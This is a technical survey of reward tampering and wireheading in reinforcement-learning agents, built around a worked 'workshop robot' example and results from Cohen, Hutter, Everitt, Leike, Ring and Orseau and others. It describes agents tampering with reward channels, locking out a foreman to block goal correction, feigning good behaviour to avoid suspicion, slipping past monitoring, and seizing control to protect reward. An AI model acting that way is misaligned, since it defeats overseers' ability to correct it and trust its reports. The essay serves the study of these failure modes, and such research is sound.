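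AIXI's prior favors shorter programs, so if the proximal hypothesis takes k more bits to write down than the distal one, it starts with 2^(−k) times the weight. A workshop robot that has this prior and considers only these two hypotheses tests the channel if the episode is longer than 3 × 2^k + 2.5 steps, so each additional bit roughly doubles the episode length required. For a gap of 10 bits, that length is 3,075 steps. For 20 bits it is about 3.1 million, and for 100 bits about 4 × 10^30.

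If an agent has only ever needed the rules of chess, describing a planet with a computer on it surely takes many more than 100 extra bits, so Cohen's concession holds for any realistic horizon. But an agent that manages a factory or a computer network already needs a detailed model of cameras, cables and software to do its job. The proximal hypothesis then only has to refer to a different part of that model, which might take very few bits. So the wider an agent's job, the more plausible assumption 3 becomes. Since the required horizon is exponential in k, a fairly modest change in what the agent has to know can change the answer from "never" to "immediately".

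One of the interviewers suggests teaching the agent that tampering doesn't count. A few times during training, the designers could hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera and press a button to mark those rewards as wrong. Cohen answers that another proximal hypothesis would fit equally well, namely that reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody has pressed the button. This hypothesis is slightly longer than the old proximal one, while the distal one has not changed. He says he would be interested in work on whether designers could keep adding such complications until the agent no longer considered the proximal hypothesis. By the formula above, ten extra bits would multiply the necessary horizon by about a thousand, so the idea may be more useful than it first appears. It depends on the agent preferring short hypotheses, and whether neural networks share this bias is a separate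 question.

#### What does it cost to find out?

Cohen defends assumption 4 by pointing out that a brilliant agent can usually devise an experiment that sacrifices little reward. In the workshop, the agent gives up 1.2 in reward to run the test, which is a fifth of what honest work earns in ten steps but only a fiftieth of what it earns in a hundred. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would lose too much from almost any experiment, and Cohen accepts that the argument doesn't apply to sufficiently short-sighted agents.

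Experiments can also be risky. Suppose again that someone checks the channel as the robot tampers and, with probability d, catches it and cuts off all later reward. A ten-step robot that is certain tampering works will tamper if d is below 1/3. With p at 0.5, the test is worth 6.9(1 − d), so the robot takes the risk only if d is below 0.13. Monitoring too weak to deter an agent that knows the channel is vulnerable may therefore still keep an unsure agent from finding out.

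#### From tampering to catastrophe

Assumptions 5 and 6 aren't needed in the workshop, because nobody there notices the tampering. In the real world, people would notice and switch the agent off. The interviewers ask why an agent wouldn't overwrite the memory cell that stores its reward, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that overwriting the cell brings lasting reward only if nobody can restore it, so the agent would also have to stop people from doing so. It would then keep using resources to make its position slightly safer, for example by defending against a comet that might hit the camera, since raising the probability of permanent maximal reward from 1 − 10^(−6) to 1 − 10^(−7) is still an improvement. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Decoder that humanity would likely not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

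That conclusion requires much stronger assumptions than the case for tampering does. The agent must plan over very long periods, have a way to gain control and be able to outwit everyone who tries to stop it. Cohen doubts that moderately capable agents would cause smaller disasters of the same type, because anything that looked bad would get them shut down and so earn them little reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly argues that an agent that expects to take over eventually might pursue its ordinary rewards until then only to avoid suspicion. If these arguments are right, years of honest work may show only that the agent had not yet found a safe way to tamper.

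### Why more data may not settle the doubt

An agent can reason without error and still never learn what produces its reward, even with unlimited experience. Suppose the workshop robot starts with p = 0.2 and plans only within each ten-step episode. Testing the channel has an expected return of 9 × 0.2 + 4.8 × 0.8 = 5.64, which is less than the 6 it gets from working, so the robot works instead. By the end of the episode it has seen ten rewards of 0.6, which it expected under both hypotheses, so p is still 0.2. Every later episode goes the same way, and after a million of them the robot knows no more about the channel than it did at the start.

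The result depends on how far ahead the robot plans. If someone restores the channel between episodes and the robot plans for two episodes at once, it can use in the second what it learned in the first. Testing is then worth 18 × 0.2 + 10.8 × 0.8 = 12.24, compared with 12 for honest work, so the robot tests. In general, a robot that plans for N episodes tests when p is above 1.2/(3N + 1.2), so for any p above zero, it tests if N is large enough. If p is 0.001, N must be at least 400.

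An accident can also settle the question. Suppose a fly lands on the lens, and the reward drops although the work is going well. The proximal hypothesis predicts the drop. If the distal hypothesis gives a coincidental drop one chance in twenty, the odds in favor of the proximal hypothesis rise by a factor of 20, and p goes from 0.2 to 0.83, which is above even the threshold for irreversible tampering. Cohen's claim that both hypotheses fit the past equally well holds only if nothing surprising has happened yet, and real sensors fail fairly often.

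#### AIXI and its prior

The same difficulty affects AIXI, the most general Bayes-optimal agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior. It doesn't earn the highest possible reward in every environment. AIXI is also not computable, so it can serve only as a theoretical standard.

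"Weighted by AIXI's own prior" is a large qualification, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on which universal Turing machine runs it. For an agent that only predicts, this hardly matters, since a different machine changes the total number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor receives the next piece of data whatever it predicted, but an agent's actions determine what data it gets. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the policy it follows, but it may never learn the consequences of other policies.

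Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy π, such as "always work", they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation, which they call going to hell. Their prior puts a weight of 1/2 on this environment and a weight of ε/2 on the ordinary mixture of all environments, where ε is a small number. Both make the same predictions as long as the agent follows π, so its belief in the hell environment stays at 1/(1 + ε).

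Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of its future rewards. A deviation leads to hell with probability 1/(1 + ε) and otherwise has value at most 1, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects a value above ε from doing so. With ε = 0.1, a robot that has learned to expect about 0.6 per step from honest work will never touch the channel.

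Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent that cares about only a finite number of steps, any policy, good or bad, is the only optimal one under some universal prior, at least in the situations that the policy itself leads to. In a ten-step workshop, AIXI with one such prior always works, and AIXI with another always tampers on step 1. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, mention AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" as if it were a settled property. This is too strong as a general claim about AIXI, because it also requires an assumption about the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard but repeats the warning that a bad prior can keep it from ever converging to optimal behavior.

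Even if nobody would build an agent with a dogmatic prior, an agent with a reasonable one may never find out what produces its reward. The robot with p = 0.2 never does, and it has only a mild belief, a short horizon and a job that gives enough reward. Leike and Hutter say we should regard the machines behind their bad priors as unnatural, but they also report that attempts to define a natural machine have failed, so there is no agreed standard from which a dogmatic prior departs.

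One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward, which is, in Leike and Hutter's words, "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". A more useful exception is a Bayes-optimal agent in a finite Markov decision process where it can always get back to any state. This agent converges to optimal behavior if its effective horizon grows without limit, because it can recover from every experiment and always has enough time left to benefit from it. The workshop comes close to this case when the channel is restored and the robot plans for more and more episodes, which is why the threshold of 1.2/(3N + 1.2) shrinks toward zero.

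### Agents that never stop exploring

The convergence theorem for Q-learning avoids the problem by requiring the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. A Bayes-optimal agent, however, explores only when it expects exploring to lead to more reward, and it can reasonably decide to stop.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which one action always yields a reward of 1/2. Another yields 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to that date never coming. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9. At the start, trying the uncertain action once and then acting on the result is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the uncertain action on step 100 and gets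 nothing, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again and won't find out if the action starts yielding 1 on step 101. Likewise, a robot that has found the panel locked may have good reason never to try it again, even if someone later leaves it open.

Some theorists want a stronger guarantee, called strong asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward converges to the best still achievable from wherever it has ended up. In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed this criterion as impossible to satisfy, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that satisfies it if its horizon is bounded. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more.

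Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that an agent with this guarantee will carry out every computable plan of any finite length infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent opens the panel five times and then never again. There is a computable environment that matches the real one until the sixth opening and then gives the maximum reward forever. Because the agent never opens the panel a sixth time, its experience would be the same in both environments, and in the second it would miss out on maximum reward forever. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

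It follows that any event either happens at some point or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. The paper's title comes from applying this to the agent's own destruction. The agent is eventually either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could no longer destroy itself. The theorem also covers tampering, so an asymptotically optimal agent that keeps access to its reward channel will eventually tamper with it, whatever prior it started with.

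The proof assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. Successful and permanent tampering would do that, so the assumption fails in the worlds where tampering is most attractive. This doesn't matter much in practice, because the paper also reports that all the asymptotically optimal agents discovered so far try everything even without the assumption. One of them uses Thompson sampling: it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. A workshop robot that did this once per episode, with p = 0.2, would tamper in each episode with probability 0.2 until it had learned the truth. It would have an 89% chance of tampering at least once in the first ten episodes, whereas the Bayes-optimal robot with the same beliefs never tampers.

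Asymptotic optimality may not be a good goal. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out without taking the risk. Leike and Hutter object that even a weaker version of asymptotic optimality, which requires good performance only on average over time, forces an agent to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A sensible agent would leave some questions open, but then its behavior, including whether it tampers, continues to depend on its initial beliefs.

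### The delusion box

In 2011, more than a decade before Cohen's interview, Ring and Orseau asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* what different kinds of AIXI-like agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. The paper introduced the delusion box, which observations from the outside world pass through before they reach the agent. At every step, the agent supplies a small program that determines what the box does to them. At first this program leaves the observations unchanged.

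Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ in what they maximize. The reinforcement learning agent maximizes reward, which is part of what it observes. It programs the box to replace the reward with 1 and can leave its other observations intact, so it still knows what is happening in the world. They show that the agent will do this if its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box, though a lower probability may be enough. For r = 0.6 the threshold is 0.71, a little higher than the workshop's 2/3, because they assume in favor of not tampering that, if there is no box, an agent that didn't try to use one would have received the maximum reward.

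The goal-seeking agent gets a single payoff when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the payoff. It uses the box if faking the observations is quicker than achieving the goal. If achieving the goal takes ten steps but faking the observations takes three, the agent will use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is more than 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent gets a payoff whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce perfectly predictable observations. Both agents have to replace their real observations with fake ones, so they can no longer observe the outside world.

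The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It can't learn anything about the world beyond the box from observations it has written itself, so Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently. In the workshop, such an agent would probably still open the panel once. With p = 0.2, the test would give it about 0.72 bits of information on average, while another day of routine work would give it none. After that, it would have no reason to leave the channel doctored or to keep working. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes it as an agent that needs no teacher, and proves that it is strongly asymptotically optimal for a certain class of horizons. But this also means that designers can't direct it toward a task by rewarding it.

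Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. In a footnote, they also assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe in the box as strongly as the argument requires. This skips the step Cohen's argument concentrates on, which is how the agent would come to hold that belief. A robot that never tests its channel would never acquire it, so the delusion box shows what an agent would do once convinced, but not whether it would become convinced.

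In the second half of the paper, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. Once the reinforcement learning agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, its total reward can fall only if its code is changed so that it stops doing so. In a simplified case with two possible programs, Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Cohen's agent, which defends against comets, has much the same priorities.

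Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeker can't fake its payoff by choosing its own inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* instead proposes having the agent calculate its utility from its model of the environment, so that it would gain nothing by feeding itself false observations.

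## What if the agent optimizes something other than the reward it receives?

The workshop robot tampers because the 1.0 that the channel reads afterward counts toward its objective just as reward for work does. An agent with a different objective may gain nothing from tampering, however well it optimizes. Researchers have proposed several such objectives, some of which replace received reward altogether, while others count only part of it or count it more cautiously.

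### Scoring the future with the present reward function

When a standard agent chooses an action at step k, it maximizes the sum of

R(S_t; θ_t)

over all later steps t, so it can gain by changing the later settings θ_t of its reward function. Everitt and colleagues analyze an agent that instead maximizes the sum of

R(S_t; θ_k),

where θ_k is the settings at the moment it chooses. This agent predicts which states a plan would lead to and scores them all with the reward function it has now. It can't change θ_k, because those settings are already in place when it acts. Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to need this idea, in 2007, for "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function.

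Suppose the workshop robot can tamper by making its scoring code always return 1.0. The present code gives an idle robot 0, so a plan to edit the code on step 1 and then idle scores 0, while ten steps of work score 6.0. The robot may predict that the channel would read 1.0 after the edit, but that reading doesn't count toward the plan's score.

If the settings change, the agent will use the new ones for its next choice, so it may pursue different things at different times. Its response depends on whether it takes the change into account when it plans. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 for each step of cutting parts, and the foreman wants it to sand them instead. At the end of step 1, the foreman will install a reward function that gives 0.6 for sanding and nothing for cutting, unless the robot spends that step locking the foreman out.

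A robot that foresees its change of objective expects to spend nine steps sanding, which its present function scores at 0. Allowing the switch is therefore worth 0.6, from one step of cutting, while locking the foreman out is worth 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, so it chooses the lockout. A robot that ignores the change plans as if it would keep cutting to the end. It values cutting on step 1 at 6.0 and the lockout at 5.4, so it cuts. The foreman then makes the switch, and the robot sands from step 2 on.

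The same thing happens in the world of rocks and diamonds, where the installed reward function wrongly favors rocks until the agent visits the user. The agent that foresees the change leaves the settings alone, avoids the user and gathers rocks. Once it has brought in both rocks, the intended reward is −2 per step, worse than the −1 from the standard agent that tampers. The agent that ignores the change gets corrected and gathers diamonds, as the designers wanted, but only because the shortest way to the rocks in this grid crosses the user's tile and it has no reason to go around. If the user stood a few steps off the route, this agent would have no reason to visit and would gather rocks.

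*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an older result that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. "Harmless" here must mean harmless to the agent's current goal. The agent will protect that goal, which suits the designers if the goal is right but keeps them from correcting it if it is wrong. *The Veto Variable* itself concludes that an agent will treat the process that sets its goals, including the people involved, as one more variable to shape. That is true of the agent that foresees its change of objective, but not of the one that ignores it.

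Both versions depend on two assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise an agent might rewrite its function to convince others that it will cooperate with them. The function must also score only what happens in the world, not its own later settings. Under these assumptions, Everitt and colleagues show that the agent that ignores changes has no incentive to influence its reward function. For the agent that foresees changes, they show only that the one incentive it can have is to preserve the function, and this result also requires that the settings carry no information about how the world will develop. Without this third assumption, the agent might alter the function to learn from the user's reaction.

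Which version is better depends on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to change it. Designers may also get one version without choosing it, since earlier analyses suggest that, by default, some variants of SARSA, an on-policy learning method, take the change into account while Q-learning ignores it.

If the reward function scores camera images, neither version stops a robot from holding a photograph of finished parts up to the camera, because the present code gives the photograph 1.0 too. One answer is to score the agent's beliefs instead of its observations, as in the proposal for agents that calculate utility from their own model of the environment. A robot that has taped a photograph over the lens believes the photograph is there and no parts are on the bench. But the reward function then has to read those beliefs correctly,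 and their format can change. One model might store 90% confidence that the parts are finished as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained one as (0.1, 0.9), so the same reward function would encourage the opposite behavior.

### Treating received reward as evidence

An agent that scores the future with its present reward function will still pursue the wrong goal if that function is wrong. Designers can try to avoid this by having the agent maximize the intended reward instead. The agent doesn't know the intended reward, so it assigns probabilities to the possibilities and treats rewards, instructions and corrections as evidence about which is right. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. A well-known example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers what a person wants from their actions.

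Suppose the workshop robot thinks each step of work might be worth 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 to its designers. If it tampers on step 1 and then idles, it achieves nothing of value under any of these hypotheses, so tampering has an expected value of 0 whatever their probabilities. The robot can see that the channel would read 1.0, but it also knows that tampering would cause that reading.

This argument works only because every hypothesis values the work. Suppose the robot also gives probability q to the possibility that the designers simply want high readings, and believes that otherwise they value each step of work at 0.6. Tampering is then worth 9q, and the robot tampers if q is above 2/3. For the Bayes-optimal robot that maximizes received reward, being able to go back to work lowered this threshold to 2/7, because it could learn what produces its reward by trying the channel. Here, the robot can't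 learn what the designers want from a trial, because it already knows that a doctored channel reads 1.0 whatever they want.

A direct learner has a reason to consult people. If the robot thinks it equally likely that the designers want only bolts or only brackets, guessing is worth 0.5 × 6.0 = 3.0. Spending one step to ask the foreman is worth 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Faking the foreman's answer would waste the step and leave the robot guessing, which is worth 2.7. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for the present reward function, such an agent's only incentive to influence the data users provide is to make it more informative. Designers usually want this, but Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent might forcefully interrogate a user to learn more.

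The weak point is the likelihood, the rule for how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't check this rule against experience, and the designers have to supply it. If they get it wrong, the agent may end up with a tampered channel even though it never had a reason to tamper.

For example, suppose the robot is 99% sure that the designers want it to work and 1% sure that they want it to stand idle. A fault makes the channel read 1.0 while the robot is idle. If the designers specified that a channel gives such a false reading one time in a thousand, the odds that they want it idle become 0.01 to 0.00099, so one reading raises the probability from 1% to 91%. Now suppose they also included a 5% chance that the channel is permanently broken. A broken channel would be just as likely to produce this reading, so the probability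 that they want the robot idle rises only to about one in six and stays there however often the reading repeats. But the designers have to think of the fault in advance, and a capable agent may reach many situations they have not thought of.

### When no reading is trustworthy

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds a corruption function to the ordinary Markov decision process. For each state, this function turns the intended reward into the received one. The agent sees only received rewards, and its regret is how much less intended reward it earns than it would if it knew which world it was in.

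They prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the agent can't rule out any intended rewards or any kind of corruption, then its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every intended reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to keep all the readings the same. In the mirror image of the workshop, a step of work is worth 0.4 and a step of tampering or idling is worth 1.0. Whatever the robot does, its total intended rewards in the two worlds add up to 10.

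| Robot | Intended total in the workshop | Intended total in the mirror image | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Tampers on step 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Tosses a coin between the two | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The robot cannot learn which of the two worlds it is in, no matter how much experience it has. Tossing a coin halves the worst-case regret, and by the theorem no robot can do better.

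The mirror image is far-fetched, and the theorem mainly shows that designers need to assume something about the corruption. Even fairly generous assumptions may not be enough. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues next suppose that some states are known to be safe, that only a few of the others are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high intended rewards are common. Under these assumptions, they construct cases in which an agent that maximizes expected intended reward, using readings only as evidence, has nearly the worst possible regret. With 100 risky states and rewards between 0 and 1, it loses 0.99 per step in the long run. After seeing every reading, the agent settles in the state whose reading looks best under its prior, but it can't rule out that this state is corrupt and nearly worthless.

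An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the state corrupts the reading, the agent has no other reading to check it against. Decoupled feedback remedies this by letting the agent learn about a state's reward while it is somewhere else. Suppose there are two states, A and B, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent perceives there. An ordinary agent that reads 0 in A and 1 in B can't tell whether the true values are 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about both values from each state. If it gets 0 for A and 1 for B in both places, those values must be correct, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt.

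In general, suppose that at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe that state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, since most of those observations must be correct. If the agent then maximizes expected intended reward, its average regret per step shrinks to zero. In the workshop, the foreman might assess a recording of the robot's day from an office that the robot can't reach.

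Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues use this condition to address a dispute about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Some researchers argued that such agents are safe because they treat what they perceive only as evidence, and so have no incentive to corrupt it. But the agent sees what a person does only in the state the agent is currently in. In one constructed example, a sensory fault makes a person who wants to leave a state look like one who wants to stay. Because the agent considers faults unlikely, it concludes that the person likes the state, and it stays there forever. Stories about human values and careful laboratory evaluations meet the condition more easily, because they can describe states that the agent isn't in.

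The majority vote protects against senses that are faulty in particular places. It doesn't help if every source shares the same error, as when a foreman overrates shiny parts wherever the foreman is.

When decoupled feedback isn't available, designers can also make the agent optimize less hard. A quantilizing agent picks at random among the states whose readings exceed some threshold, instead of seeking the state with the highest reading. Under the same generous assumptions, if a fraction f of the states is corrupt, the right threshold keeps long-run regret per step at or below 1 − (1 − √f)². This bound is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, but 0.53 if one in ten is. So the method works well only if tampering is one rare option among many good ones.

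### Learning processes that an agent can steer

A direct learner treats the intended reward as a fact about the world. Many practical schemes instead define the agent's goal as whatever some procedure outputs, such as the answer a person gives when asked. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue a goal while still learning it this way.

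In their example, a child adopts the career recommended by the first parent it asks. Success as a banker is easy and worth 10, while success as a doctor is worth 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because the goal depends only on the environment and asking either parent just reveals it.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. This makes the learning process riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can change its expected outcome. If asking the mother has a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, because it ends up with 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. It does this to make the banker's standard apply, even though asking the mother scores lower than asking the father by both the banker's standard (9 instead of 10) and the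 doctor's (0 instead of 1).

Armstrong and colleagues prove that optimizing an unriggable process never leads to a guaranteed loss of this kind. However, any riggable process can be made to produce one just by relabeling its reward functions.

An agent can still tamper with an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that makes it get reward if its opponent wins instead. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses its goal because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

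They also trained agents by Q-learning on a small grid containing the two parents, a pile of money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". The agent that learned in the ordinary way never asked either parent. Without asking, it treated the two careers as equally likely, so it took the money for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the correct standard, its reward was −0.1. This agent resembles the one that walks around the user to keep collecting rocks, except that it avoids information about its goal rather than a change to it.

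Their remedy is to define the goal counterfactually. An agent told to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write in the envelope itself. If it is instead told to maximize the reward that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, it learns nothing about the goal from what it writes. More generally, designers choose a harmless default policy and define the goal as what the agent would have learned by following it. On the grid, the default was to go straight to the mother. The agent worked out that she would have said "doctor", went directly to the stethoscope and received 0.9.

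With a counterfactual goal, designers don't have to write a likelihood by hand if the agent can learn how people's feedback comes about. But Everitt and colleagues point out that such a goal can also make the agent ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. More generally, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent learn by an uninfluenceable process but plan as if nobody will ever replace that process, which leaves it with no reason to resist if someone does.

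### Counting only reward given inside a sealed room

The remaining designs keep received reward as the objective. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text to a screen, and the operator types in replies and rewards. BoMAI maximizes only the reward of the current episode. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens and sets the episode's remaining rewards to 0.

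The agent therefore cannot affect the outside world until all the rewards it cares about are final. Suppose the workshop robot is in such a room and the controls of its reward channel are outside. If it persuades the foreman to open the door on step 1 and adjust the controls, it gets 0 for the episode instead of 6.0. The robot has no incentive to gain power in the outside world, even if it sees how to do so.

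But the agent has to believe this, and the proximal hypothesis makes that harder. BoMAI might suspect that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell contains, and that it could trick an operator who has left the room into starting a process that later changes the cell.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter respond with a prior that gives a model of the world less weight for every cell of memory it needs to simulate an episode. BoMAI plans with its single most probable model. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to keep track of those events during the episode, which should take more memory than simulating the room alone. If this is right, a severe enough penalty ensures, with probability as close to 1 as desired, that the agent eventually uses only models in which influencing the outside world brings no reward.

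They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over for some episodes to explore. The mentor becomes less likely to take over as the agent has less left to learn.

Nobody can run this agent, because it has to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. The safety result applies only in the limit, and the arguments about the period before it are informal. The claim about memory is an assumption with thin evidence. The evidence is that, in a public collection of reinforcement learning agents, those that performed above the median used more memory in larger environments.

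The guarantee also doesn't cover tampering inside the room. The operator is part of the reward process, and a workshop robot that can persuade the foreman to give it top marks on step 1 still expects 9.0. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter accept that BoMAI will aim for convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize correct answers. They consider this problem safe enough to fix by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal.

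Farquhar and colleagues studied a one-step agent, which has an even shorter horizon and needs no sealed room. It has the same incentive to mislead whoever supplies its reward.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

The Bayes-optimal robot tests its channel because it weighs a possible gain of 3.0 against a possible loss of 1.2. A more cautious robot might care only about the loss. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

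Suppose β is 0.95 and the robot considers both the distal and the proximal hypothesis. It earns 6.0 by working, whichever is true. If the distal hypothesis is true, it earns 0 by tampering irreversibly and 4.8 by running a test that it can abandon. The robot therefore works. It tampers only if the probability p of the proximal hypothesis exceeds 0.95, because it then no longer considers the distal one.

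A high threshold doesn't guarantee that the agent won't tamper, since accidents can push p past it. When a fly landed on the lens, p rose from 0.2 to 0.83. A second such accident would raise it to 0.99, and a robot with β = 0.95 would then tamper.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem depends on another kind of model. For any event that has never happened, such as the robot opening the control panel, there is a model that matches the true world until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. No observation before the event can rule out this model, because its predictions until then are the same as the true world's. This is the hell of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but here a weight above 1 − β, instead of one half, is enough to keep the model on the list. As long as it stays there, opening the panel has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent does something else or hands the decision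 to a human mentor.

The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the hell model. If w is one in a million and the designers want this probability to be below 1%, 1 − β must be below 10^(−8). The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it in advance, provided it isn't too complex for the agent's models to recognize.

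Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent relies on the mentor to show it what works. In the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

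Like BoMAI, this agent is computable in practice only for very simple sets of models. The designers also have to choose β without knowing w. If they set β very close to 1 to be safe, the agent becomes just as reluctant to do beneficial things that nobody has done before.

Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to wireheading only informally, in an appendix, and say they have not settled the matter. They advise readers to take their worrying argument about ordinary Bayesian agents more seriously than their reassuring one about pessimistic agents. The theorem also covers only unprecedented events. If the mentor ever opens the panel and turns up the reward, that action has a precedent, and the theorem no longer shows that the agent will avoid it.

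## What does training settle about tampering states it never visited?

Training can run forever and still leave some situations out. Suppose that whenever the workshop robot reaches for its reward channel, a guard cancels the attempt and makes it do a step of work instead. After a billion episodes, the robot has seen every consequence of working but has never seen what happens when it tampers. If the guard then leaves, the robot's behavior depends on the values it started with and on how its learning method generalizes from working to a situation it has never been in.

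### A blocked action keeps its starting value

A robot learns a table of values, with one entry for each action at each time step. Its designers must fill in every entry before training begins, and they set the entries for tampering to q. Each time the robot works, it moves the entry for working toward the reward it received plus the value of the action it took next. With n steps left, that entry settles at 0.6n, which falls from 6.0 on step 1 to 0.6 on step 10. The robot never tampers, so the entries for tampering stay at q, and Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem doesn't apply.

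A greedy robot always takes the action with the higher entry. Once the guard has left, it tampers on the first step where q exceeds the value of working. If q is 0, it never tampers. If q is 5, it works for two steps and tampers on step 3, where working is worth 4.8. Its total reward is then 8.2, of which its designers would endorse 1.2. If q is above 6, it tampers at once. The true value of tampering, 9.0 on step 1 and 7.0 on step 3, does not affect these choices.

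Learning after the guard has left may not change much either. The robot with q = 5 corrects its entry for step 3 from 5 to 7.0 and keeps tampering there, without finding out that step 1 would have been better. The robot with q = 0 never tries tampering. Zero is a common starting value, but designers sometimes choose high ones so that the agent tries each action until experience lowers its value. If a guard blocks tampering during training, experience never lowers the value of tampering.

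The learning rule also matters. Standard Q-learning updates an entry toward the reward plus the highest entry for the next step, even if the guard would block the corresponding action, so the starting value affects the entries for working. With q = 5, the highest entry on step 10 is 5, so working seems to be worth 5.6 on step 9, 6.2 on step 8, and 10.4 on step 1. Working now and tampering later always looks better than tampering now, so the robot puts off tampering until step 10, when it brings nothing.

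| Starting value q | Updates toward the action it took next | Updates toward the highest next entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never tampers | Never tampers |
| 5 | Tampers on step 3 | Tampers on step 10 |
| 7 | Tampers on step 1 | Tampers on step 10 |

### When a supervisor overrides the agent

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyze overrides like the guard's in general. They add to the Markov decision process a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, which may differ from the one the policy chose. They then work out what several learning methods converge to in this setting.

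Q-learning and "virtual Sarsa", which updates toward an action sampled from its own policy, both converge to the best policy for a world without overrides. "Empirical Sarsa" updates toward the action actually executed. It doesn't always converge, but when it does, the agent accounts for future overrides while ignoring the current one. Evolution strategies, which adjust a policy using only its total reward, search for the policy that earns the most with the overrides in place.

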